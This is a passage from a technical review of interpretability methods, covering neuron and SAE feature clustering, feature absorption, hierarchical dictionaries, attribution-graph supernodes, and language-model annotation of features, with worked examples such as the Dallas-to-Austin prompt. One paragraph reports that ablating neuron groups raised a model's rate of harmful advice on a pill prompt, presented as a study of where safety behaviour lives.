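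A group can be easier to interpret than its members. In the same example, tigers may be the only inputs that activate all three units. Zhang and colleagues prove that for SAEs with ReLU, some combination of units can exactly pick out a concept only if no other input lies between the concept's examples in the model's internal space (more precisely, the convex hull of the examples must not touch the rest of the data). "Mathematics except algebra" would often fail this condition, because algebra inputs may lie between inputs from other areas of mathematics. The theorem concerns which concepts suitable units could pick out, but training may not find those units.

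### From an overview to automatic groups

The image-classifier experts who worked with Liu and colleagues wanted clusters mainly to know where to start looking. The resulting tool, CNNVis, assumes that neurons with similar activations play similar roles. It averages each neuron's activation over the training images of each class:

$$a_n(c_i) = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} a_n\big(s_j^{(i)}\big)$$

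Here $s_j^{(i)}$ is the *j*th of the $N_i$ images in class $c_i$. The network in the case studies had ten classes and 50,000 training images, so this reduces each neuron's record from 50,000 numbers to ten. A standard clustering algorithm then groups neurons with similar records. For each cluster, CNNVis picks a few neurons near the centre as representatives and shows the image patches that activate them most.

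Ten averages leave out a lot, so neurons that detect different things can look alike. For example, a neuron for blue patches and one for horizontal stripes might both be active on ships and aeroplanes. One expert found a neuron for patches of colour in a cluster mostly of neurons for stripes, and moved it to a better cluster. Liu and colleagues expected such errors and let users drag neurons between clusters.

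Features from the centre of a cluster illustrate its theme well, but they are a poor test of its label because misfits are more likely to be near the edge. Random members or the outermost ones provide a better test.

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, automated more of the process and allowed a neuron to join several groups. NeurFlow starts at the output neuron for one class and works backwards through an image classifier. It represents each neuron *a* by $V_a$, the 50 image patches that activate it most, and looks for a small set *S* of neurons in the previous layer whose removal changes those patches most. If $V_a^{\bar{S}}$ is the set of top patches after the removal, the best *S* has the lowest overlap:

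$$L(S, a) = \frac{|V_a^{\bar{S}} \cap V_a|}{|V_a|}$$

If 40 of the original 50 patches are still at the top, the overlap is 0.8. Trying every set would take too long, so NeurFlow ranks neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their influence and usually keeps 16. Cao and colleagues compared these choices with 100 random sets for each of 50 neurons per layer, at three set sizes. The random sets did better in only a few cases, and by a negligible margin.

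NeurFlow next divides each neuron's patches into sets whose members the network represents similarly, and merges matching sets from different neurons. Neurons that share a merged set form a group, so a neuron with two meanings can appear in two groups. GPT-4o then names each group from its patches and describes how groups in one layer contribute to groups in the next. There is less evidence for the names than for the groups, and it consists mainly of a worked example for the class "great white shark".

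Cao and colleagues measure whether an image contains a group's pattern by dividing each neuron's activation by its maximum and taking the geometric mean of the results. Scaled activations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 give a score of 0.2, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6. A high score therefore requires every neuron in the group to be active, as with the three tiger units.

NeurFlow used this score to investigate images that a ResNet-50 had wrongly classified as bees. An earlier study had suggested that flower petals were the cause, because captions of such images often mentioned them. In one late layer, NeurFlow found three groups of neurons, for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most of the misclassified images scored highly on both petals and green backgrounds. Masking all the neurons in either of those groups changed the prediction from "bee" to something else, while masking random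 neurons made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the two groups matter to the classifier, and that green backgrounds are a second misleading cue, which the captions had not revealed.

NeurFlow builds a separate diagram for each class, which includes only the neurons that influence that class. Covering every class an ImageNet classifier can recognise would require 1,000 diagrams.

### Replacing 2,048 neurons with ten combinations

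Principal component analysis (PCA) is an alternative to sorting neurons into clusters. It finds weighted combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation in a dataset. To find misleading cues in ImageNet, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) applied PCA to the 2,048 neurons that feed the last layer of a ResNet-50.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of those neurons on image *x*, and $w_k$ the weights that connect them to class *k*. Multiplying the two lists item by item gives $\psi_k(x)$, the contribution of each neuron to the class's score. PCA on the training images of class *k* then yields perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, and the contribution of component *l* is

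$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big) \, \big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k, \, v_l \big\rangle$$

where $\bar{\psi}_k$ is the average over the class. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class's score. Nothing is lost until somebody decides which components to ignore.

Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 components with the most variance. For each one, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase the component. They chose the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A reviewer looked at each altered image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heat maps of the relevant regions. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. The reviewer flagged 337 components as misleading. A second person checked these and reduced the list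 to 322, across 233 classes.

The earlier study, in which crowd workers reviewed five neurons per class, flagged almost twice as many cases, but it counted any cue outside the object. Neuhaus and colleagues counted only cues strong enough to trigger the classification without the object. When they reviewed five components per class in the earlier study's network by its looser standard, they found more misleading cues than that study had found by reviewing neurons.

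For example, several of the top neurons for the hummingbird class respond to similar images, and none of the top five revealed the bird feeder that is visible in 15% of the training images. Principal components are perpendicular, so they are less likely to repeat one another, and one of them picked out the feeder. The researchers then collected photographs of feeders and red flowers without hummingbirds, and four different classifiers labelled the examples as hummingbirds.

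They also removed the positive contributions of the flagged components. The network's ability to tell real members of a class from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.630 to 0.763, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

This success depends on favourable conditions. The last layer adds up contributions, so the decomposition is exact there, and the researchers can use the class labels to choose which images to analyse together. PCA ranks patterns by how much they vary within a class, so a cue that appears in only three training images adds little variance and may never reach the reviewer.

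### When a narrow feature silences a broad one

SAE features often form hierarchies. For example, a feature for commas falls under one for punctuation, and a feature for the word "short" falls under one for words that start with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that the broad features often unexpectedly fail to activate on some of the cases they should cover. This complicates the natural approach of labeling the broad feature first and treating the narrow ones as special cases.

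Researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 2B contain features for the first letters of words. In one SAE with 16,000 features, feature 6510 looked like a good "starts with S" feature, but it was inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting feature 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's tendency to give the right first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

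Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. If the "starts with S" and "short" directions are perpendicular and of length 1, two separate features would each have an activation of 1 on the word "short", for a total penalty of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum of both directions, it can rebuild the same state alone. The sum has a length of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Training therefore favours the version in which the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

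A toy experiment supports this account. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four artificial features, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, absorption appeared only in that pair.

"A is for Absorption" measures absorption in real models as the share of words for which a simple classifier can read the first letter from the model's internal state, but the SAE's features for that letter are inactive and one other feature has taken over their role. It reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where the broad feature is only weakened or several narrow features together take over its role.

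This is a serious problem for reviewing clusters by sample. The two features are never active on the same word, their explanations would have little in common, and their directions probably differ too much to meet most similarity thresholds. Only a comparison of their effects would reliably link them, so feature 1085 would end up in another cluster, perhaps with words about length. A reviewer who checks five members of the first-letter cluster might find one that doesn't belong, but wouldn't learn that feature 1085 is missing.

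### Dictionaries with levels

One reply is to change how the SAE learns. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put their features in a fixed order and require the first few to work without the rest. Apart from a minor auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\Big) \Big\|^2$$

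where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes. Bussmann and colleagues used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each size contains all the smaller ones, and a separate rule limits how many features are active.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later. The smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" feature, so if "starts with S" doesn't activate on the word "short", the reconstruction lacks the first-letter information and the loss goes up. The following results are for SAEs with an average of 40 active features per token.

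| Measure | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE (BatchTopK) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed to detect one first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Share of the variation reconstructed | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. Absorption fell a lot, but not to zero. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies the method to recommendation data, therefore overstates the effect by describing the nesting as preventing absorption.

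A reviewer could start with the 2,048 broadest features, which would take about 170 hours at five minutes each, compared with 5,460 hours for all 65,536. They could then move to narrower levels only where a question requires it. No one has tested whether people would find this easier. Bussmann and colleagues had GPT-4o mini explain and score 1,000 features, and these features scored about as well as standard ones. They call for tests with people.

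The levels also don't show which narrow feature belongs under which broad one. A common rule is that a child should be active only when its parent is. Under that rule, a feature active on almost every token could be the parent of nearly every other feature. *Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) confirms that the rule often pairs unrelated features, and adds a condition that parent and child must also work together in the reconstruction. The resulting SAEs learn hierarchical pairs significantly better than earlier designs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explores a different design based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the direction that fits best, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder.

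Leask and colleagues broke narrow features into broader parts. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild the decoder direction of each feature in the first SAE from a few "meta-features". A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into several meta-features, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Groups based on these meta-features can overlap, so the Einstein feature can belong to both the scientist group and the Germany group. A reviewer who had labelled the meta-features could also guess the meaning of many features before looking at any examples.

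### Whether the boundaries mean anything

Levels reduce absorption, but a model may still not have one correct set of groups. Leask and colleagues argue that even the features aren't a fixed set of units. Small dictionaries miss some concepts, and larger ones contain features that combine simpler ones. In their example, each object has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary can represent these with six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one may instead use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each object needs only one active feature.

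Clusters in this example can change completely with a small change in the similarity threshold. If the colours and shapes are perpendicular directions of equal length, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". At a threshold of 0.7, every combination links to its colour and its shape, which joins all 15 features into one group. At 0.71, no features link, so there are no groups. Real features are less tidy, so the change would be more gradual, but a reviewer could still get very different clusters by moving the threshold slightly.

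A group can be useful without being the only correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Researchers can also test a group by its effects. Masking the petal group changed the bee predictions, and the hummingbird component led to photographs that fooled other classifiers. Neither result depends on the group having a natural boundary. But both groups came from a specific question about one class, so they are weaker support for clustering a whole dictionary in advance.

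Reviewers can also focus their checks where the boundaries are least certain. In DECODE, Kim and colleagues ask people to compare similar features in pairs, which can expose arbitrary splits. People then judge whether the explanations of the remaining features fit, and whether any failure comes from the SAE or the explainer. A classifier learns from these judgements and extends them to unreviewed features. The system first recommends features typical of many others, then ones close to the border between two categories, and finally ones that several classifiers label differently. People check these differences before the system extends the labels to other features.

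Three experts used this process on a dictionary of 16,384 features. It directs human attention better than five random checks per cluster would, but it still relies on the assumption that features with similar profiles should get the same diagnosis. A feature that is unusual in some way the profile doesn't record will receive its neighbours' label.

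## Grouping the features active on a single prompt

Similarity is easier to define for one prompt than for a whole dictionary. Two features belong together if they do the same job in producing a particular output, even if they have little in common on other prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, gives the example of a model completing an acronym for the fictional National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For the acronym, it only matters that the word starts with D, and the three features promote the same later features, so a reviewer can treat them as one unit, called a supernode.

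Supernodes simplify an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output. Many studies use the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" because it associates the two cities, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin" in the graph are evidence of the two-step process.

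### From a prompt to a graph

A language model's neurons sit in its MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information between tokens. An SAE feature describes the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder feature connects an MLP layer's input to its output. Researchers can therefore use transcoders to calculate how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer.

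Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}} \, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. This removes a lot of repetition. On one prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide steps that the model really takes.

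Transcoders reproduce a model's MLP layers imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, although it may compute that output differently.

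With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly *s* feeds into *t* on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature. The sum of all such contributions determines whether the "Texas" feature becomes active. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens, and a feature that is active on two tokens gets two nodes.

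### Pruning the graph

Around a hundred features are active on each token, so even the eight-token Dallas prompt produces hundreds of nodes, and the edges of a short prompt can run into the millions. Researchers prune the graph by ranking nodes according to their influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *N* is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

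$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose that "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "Texas" feature, 30% from a "say a capital" feature and 10% directly from a "Dallas" feature, and that half the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, four times the 0.1 from its direct connection.

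Pruning keeps the fewest top-ranked nodes that together account for a chosen share of the total influence. The table shows Ameisen and colleagues' figures for a graph of another acronym prompt. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that the remaining features account for, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
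| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The size of a graph depends heavily on the threshold. Two studies of the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B ended up with 42 and 1,182 features, partly because they used thresholds of 0.4 and 0.95, respectively, and partly because they used different transcoders. No threshold reduces the graph to one node per idea, because every token has its own features and feature splitting can divide what is effectively one role among several narrow features.

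Someone then has to inspect the remaining features and decide which belong together. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite an estimate of one to two researcher-hours to fully annotate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder directions and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced the full range of groups they needed, so they grouped features by hand, based on whichever similarity mattered for the claim they were making. They sometimes included polysemantic features, such as one in the "Michael Jordan" supernode that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They didn't measure how coherent the groups were and left readers to judge.

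### Comparing what features respond to and what they promote

The members of a good supernode have similar causes and similar effects. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) turns this criterion into a clustering method. The paper traces neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, although the method also works with transcoder features. It builds the groups from many related prompts at once, such as questions about the capitals of different states.

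For each neuron *f* on each prompt, the method calculates an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

$$\text{Attr}(f) = \left( x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right)_{i=1}^{n} \qquad \text{Contrib}(f) = \left( f \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f} \right)_{j=1}^{m}$$

The first estimates how much each input token $x_i$ contributes to the neuron's activation. The second estimates how much the neuron contributes to the score $y_j$ of each likely output token. For example, a neuron in the Dallas graph might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and contribute mostly to the score of "Austin".

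Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Later layers depended increasingly on text further back. Readers of top-activating examples tend to look at the words near the highlighted token, which can mislead them about these later layers. An attribution profile can include the earlier text.

To compare two neurons, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, *p*, and of their output lists, *q*. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two, *S*, as DAFI does for its input score. It then averages *S* over the prompts on which both neurons survived pruning. If two neurons respond to nearly the same tokens (*p* = 0.9) but have different effects (*q* = 0.1), *S* is only 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the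 other suppresses it, *q* is negative and *S* is zero. In a shared group, their effects would partly cancel out, and an experiment on the group would reveal little about either neuron.

The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. With the similarities in a matrix **S** and each neuron's total similarity on the diagonal of **D**, the algorithm computes

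$$\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{I} - \mathbf{D}^{-1/2}\, \mathbf{S}\, \mathbf{D}^{-1/2}$$

The method uses the eigenvectors of **L** with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the neurons and groups neurons whose coordinates are close. The researchers set the number of groups by hand, choosing 64 for the state capitals.

Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs within those groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% for groups made by applying k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, directly to the profiles. The groups were also much more even in size than the k-means groups. But they were poorly separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own group than to any other, was only 0.19. Many neurons could probably have gone into a neighbouring group.

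A language model then describes each group's inputs and outputs, and a simulator scores the descriptions by how well they predict the profiles. Arora and colleagues compared the language model with an expert on eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question. The two did about equally well on inputs, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. On outputs, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65, though the language model's score came from the best of 20 attempts.

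Switching off groups in the Dallas graph supported the two-step account. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had completed the first step but not the second. Of the 25 groups in the graph, only these two lowered the probability of "Austin" below 85% when removed. Several others had labels such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo", because the groups came from questions about every state. A person studying the Dallas prompt would still have to discard most of them.

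The researchers also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They sorted the neurons active on about 150 variants of the prompt into 20 groups. The original prompt produced harmful responses 28% of the time. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of a group triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised the harmful share to 90%. Grouping is useful here because nobody had to guess in advance which words mattered.

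Another label, "medication safety deflection", would have misled a reviewer. Switching off this group of features eliminated harmful advice, and doubling the group raised the share of harmful advice to 38%, the opposite of what the label suggests. Across the variants of the prompt, greater attribution to the group went with less harmful advice, so the correlation also failed to predict these effects.

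### Trying features on related prompts

A feature's behaviour on one prompt is often ambiguous. In the Dallas graph, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is weakly active on the word "is". It might detect that word or help the model choose the next one. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, distinguish such cases by measuring the feature's activation on related prompts, called probes. The feature was active on "is", "as" and "the" in these probes. It was most active on a "the" directly before "capital", where its activation was about 63, compared with 3.6 on the original prompt. They conclude that it prepares the model to say "capital".

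The method, first released in November 2025, starts with a language model that picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five probes. For the Dallas prompt, these included "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The rest of the grouping follows fixed rules. The program records where each feature peaks on each probe, then assigns it the first of the roles below that fits.

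| Role | Main rule | Example of a name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-word detector | Peaks on only one word, in at least 80% of the probes | Texas |
| Output promoter | Responds at least twice as strongly to function words ("is", "the") as to content words, from layer 7 onwards | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Active across much of the text, with no sharp peak | (capital) related |
| Concept | Peaks on a range of related content words | Hopper, for features about the painter |

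An output promoter takes its name from the nearest content word within seven tokens, and every other feature takes its name from the content word that activates it most. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher who disagrees with an assignment can find the threshold responsible and change it, which would be much harder if a language model had made the assignment.

The rules placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups. Five groups represent "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas" and "Austin", and three promote the words "capital", "Texas" and "Austin". The grouped features have a completeness of 0.83. A public, human-annotated version of the graph has 21 features in five groups and a completeness of 0.70.

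Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by using them to change the model's answer. On a question about Indiana, they suppressed the Indiana groups and amplified the Minnesota groups, and the answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. If the labels were wrong, this should work no better than changing other features. One control changed random features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number in each layer. Another changed the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, up to the same total influence.

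| Question | Pairs tested | Successful swaps with labelled groups | With random features | With influential features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages for the labelled groups are higher than a researcher should expect from a single attempt. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, searched for a better strength when the usual one failed, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. At the usual strength, changing all three kinds of group succeeded for 31.5% of the pairs, and changing only the state and capital groups succeeded for 43.6%. The random control had three draws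 per pair and the same search over strengths. It succeeded for 0.2% of the pairs before that search, so the extra attempts can't explain most of the difference between the labelled groups and the control.

They also compared their groups with the human ones by trying to replace 49 other states' capitals with Austin. The swap worked in 40 cases with the automatic Dallas groups, in 38 with the human groups, and in none when the researchers shuffled the human labels. The comparison covers only one human-annotated graph, and the groups they suppressed for the other states were always automatic.

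An intervention with the human groups amplified four features on average, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups, so someone checking the evidence behind a swap would have far fewer features to inspect.

The thresholds are set by hand, so small changes to them might rearrange the groups. Birardi and Paulo partly address this concern by moving each of the four main thresholds up and down by 10%, which changed the roles of at most 1.5% of features. The four roles are still a convenient simplification, because eight to 13 clusters scored best in statistical tests. The rules also depend on a list of English function words, and a French prompt produced incoherent groups until the researchers added French ones.

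Failed swaps can be informative too. An attempt to change the model's answer from the capital of Vermont to the capital of Kansas made it name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. The group labelled "Kansas" seems to have represented Kansas cities in general, which a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect from the label alone.

### Letting a language model sort the descriptions

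Patel and colleagues use the simplest of the three methods. GPT-5 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes in three steps:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50. It can add a group if a relevant idea is missing, or leave a feature ungrouped.
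3. It reviews the result, merges groups that are equivalent for this prompt, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

At every step, GPT-5 mini also sees the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, which help it decide how fine the groups should be. In the Dallas graph, features for neighbouring southern states can share a group while Texas has its own. The instructions separate features that represent Texas from features that make the model say "Texas". They also tell GPT-5 mini to ignore most grammar and punctuation, and to keep features for other senses of a word, such as "capital" in finance, separate.

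The Dallas graph and others of its size, with 40 to 80 features, cost about five cents each. Graphs with around 585 features cost about 60 cents.

Patel and colleagues compared automatic groups with human ones using 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model describe every group, human or automatic, and tested the descriptions in two ways. In feature detection, a language model is given ten feature descriptions and picks the one that belongs to the group, so chance accuracy is 10%. In text detection, it is given ten texts and picks the five that activate the group's features, so chance accuracy is 50%.

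| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |

The lead in feature detection is weak evidence that the automatic groups are better. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions, and groups whose members have similar descriptions tend to score higher on feature detection. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their position in the graph. The three "digital" features, for example, belong together because of one letter, which their descriptions might not mention. Text detection is a fairer test because it relies on the texts themselves, and the automatic and human groups scored about the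 same on it.

The rise to 93.4% with all the features may also be partly due to an easier test. The wrong options are descriptions of ungrouped features from the same graph. Once the program has grouped every relevant feature, the ones left over are more likely to be obviously unrelated.

A stricter test checks whether the groups include a step that researchers already expect to find. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. In 97 of the 100 graphs, the program produced a group for the state or country that links the city to its capital. In two others, the right features were present but the program failed to group them, and in the last one, no such features survived pruning. Switching off the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. The groups therefore affect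 the model's answers, at least for this well-studied kind of question.

Because the method is cheap, researchers can also use it to look for interesting behaviour without a particular question in mind. Patel and colleagues applied it to 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Grouping the graphs this way would cost about 50 dollars, at five cents each, while doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, then rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The ratings were used to select ten graphs for human review, and two of those proved interesting.

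One graph was for a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have been planning to mention a river before it did so. The other graph was for a sentence about a film, cut off after "Academy Award for Best". This graph had separate groups for several award categories, which suggests that the model was considering them in parallel.

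Finding two interesting graphs out of ten is a reasonable result for a short review. But the researchers reviewed only those ten by hand, so nobody knows how many interesting graphs the filter rejected among the other 990. The findings are also still hypotheses, because the river example needs an intervention to show that the river features affected the choice of "Fork".

### What the groups can miss

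Pruning happens before grouping, so it can remove a concept whose features matter together but have little influence individually. Suppose ten narrow Texas features each carry 0.5% of the influence and the cut-off is 0.6%. Pruning removes all ten, although together they carry 5%. This is more likely with large dictionaries because of feature splitting, where one concept is divided among many narrower features.

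None of the three studies of automatic grouping measures how often this happens. Only one of the capitals graphs lacked an intermediate step, which suggests that it is uncommon for simple questions, even with only 40 to 80 features per graph. Automatic grouping makes a looser cut-off practical, because grouping ten times as many features costs 60 cents rather than taking a researcher several more hours. Arora and colleagues' approach also helps, because a neuron that falls below the cut-off on one prompt can still join a group through other prompts.

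A larger omission is that the graphs treat attention patterns as given. They can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt but not why the model moved it there, and grouping the features can't supply that explanation. Birardi and Paulo let attention change freely during their swaps, which makes the successful swaps more convincing. They suggest that this difference from the graphs may explain some of the failures.

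Patel and colleagues' method also works less well on neurons. When they repeated the capitals experiment with neurons, GPT-5 mini grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For Burlington, the transcoder version had a group for Vermont, but the neuron version did not. They suggest that many neurons represent no clear concept. Part of the gap may arise because they kept about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 transcoder features, and the additional neurons had less influence. They chose these numbers so that both versions would have a similar number of grouped items (32 neurons and 27 features).

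The low share may also reflect the use of descriptions. A polysemantic neuron is hard to describe from its top-activating texts, but it can have a clear role on a particular set of prompts. Arora and colleagues got usable groups from neurons by comparing their causes and effects on the task. Nobody has run the two methods on the same graphs, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the neurons rather than the descriptions.

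Language models also give most of the scores. Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to check whether the choice of judge affected the results. With both, the automatic groups kept their large lead in feature detection but fell slightly behind the human groups in text detection, by 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points. This addresses the concern that GPT-5 mini favours its own work, but all three judges could still miss the same problems.

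Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems and found almost none of this structure. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described a step in the calculation. About two thirds were named after symbols in the problem, such as "plus sign", and most of the rest were described as producing a number. Gemma 2 2B may not add exactly as Claude does, but the missing structure probably has more to do with the evidence given to GPT-5 mini. Ameisen and colleagues identified the features by plotting their activations on all 10,000 sums of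 two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for numbers that end in 6 is obvious in such a plot, but in five excerpts from ordinary text it could easily look like a feature for digits.

The vague groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent but not whether it reveals anything important about the computation. They leave the problem to future work and suggest giving the language model more context, including each feature's position and its connections in the graph.

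## Whether machine-written explanations need a human check

Supporters of automation accept that many machine-written explanations are bad. They argue that bad explanations get low scores, so people can discard those or review only those. Their best evidence is a comparison by Paulo and colleagues, in which fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. Critics object that the scores measure the wrong thing. If a vague explanation can score well and a careful one badly, sorting by score will hide some of the errors that a human check would catch.

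### Fifty explanations inspected by hand

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne inspected explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to explain the first 50 features in a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B. The features are in arbitrary order, so this is close to a random sample. To pass, an explanation had to cover most of the feature's activity in one or two brief sentences, survive attempts to find counterexamples, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 failed.

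| Type of failure | Explanations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that left out a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed an output-centric feature | 7 | A description of inputs for a feature that anticipates a next word about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about days and times, for a pattern that a person described in 14 |

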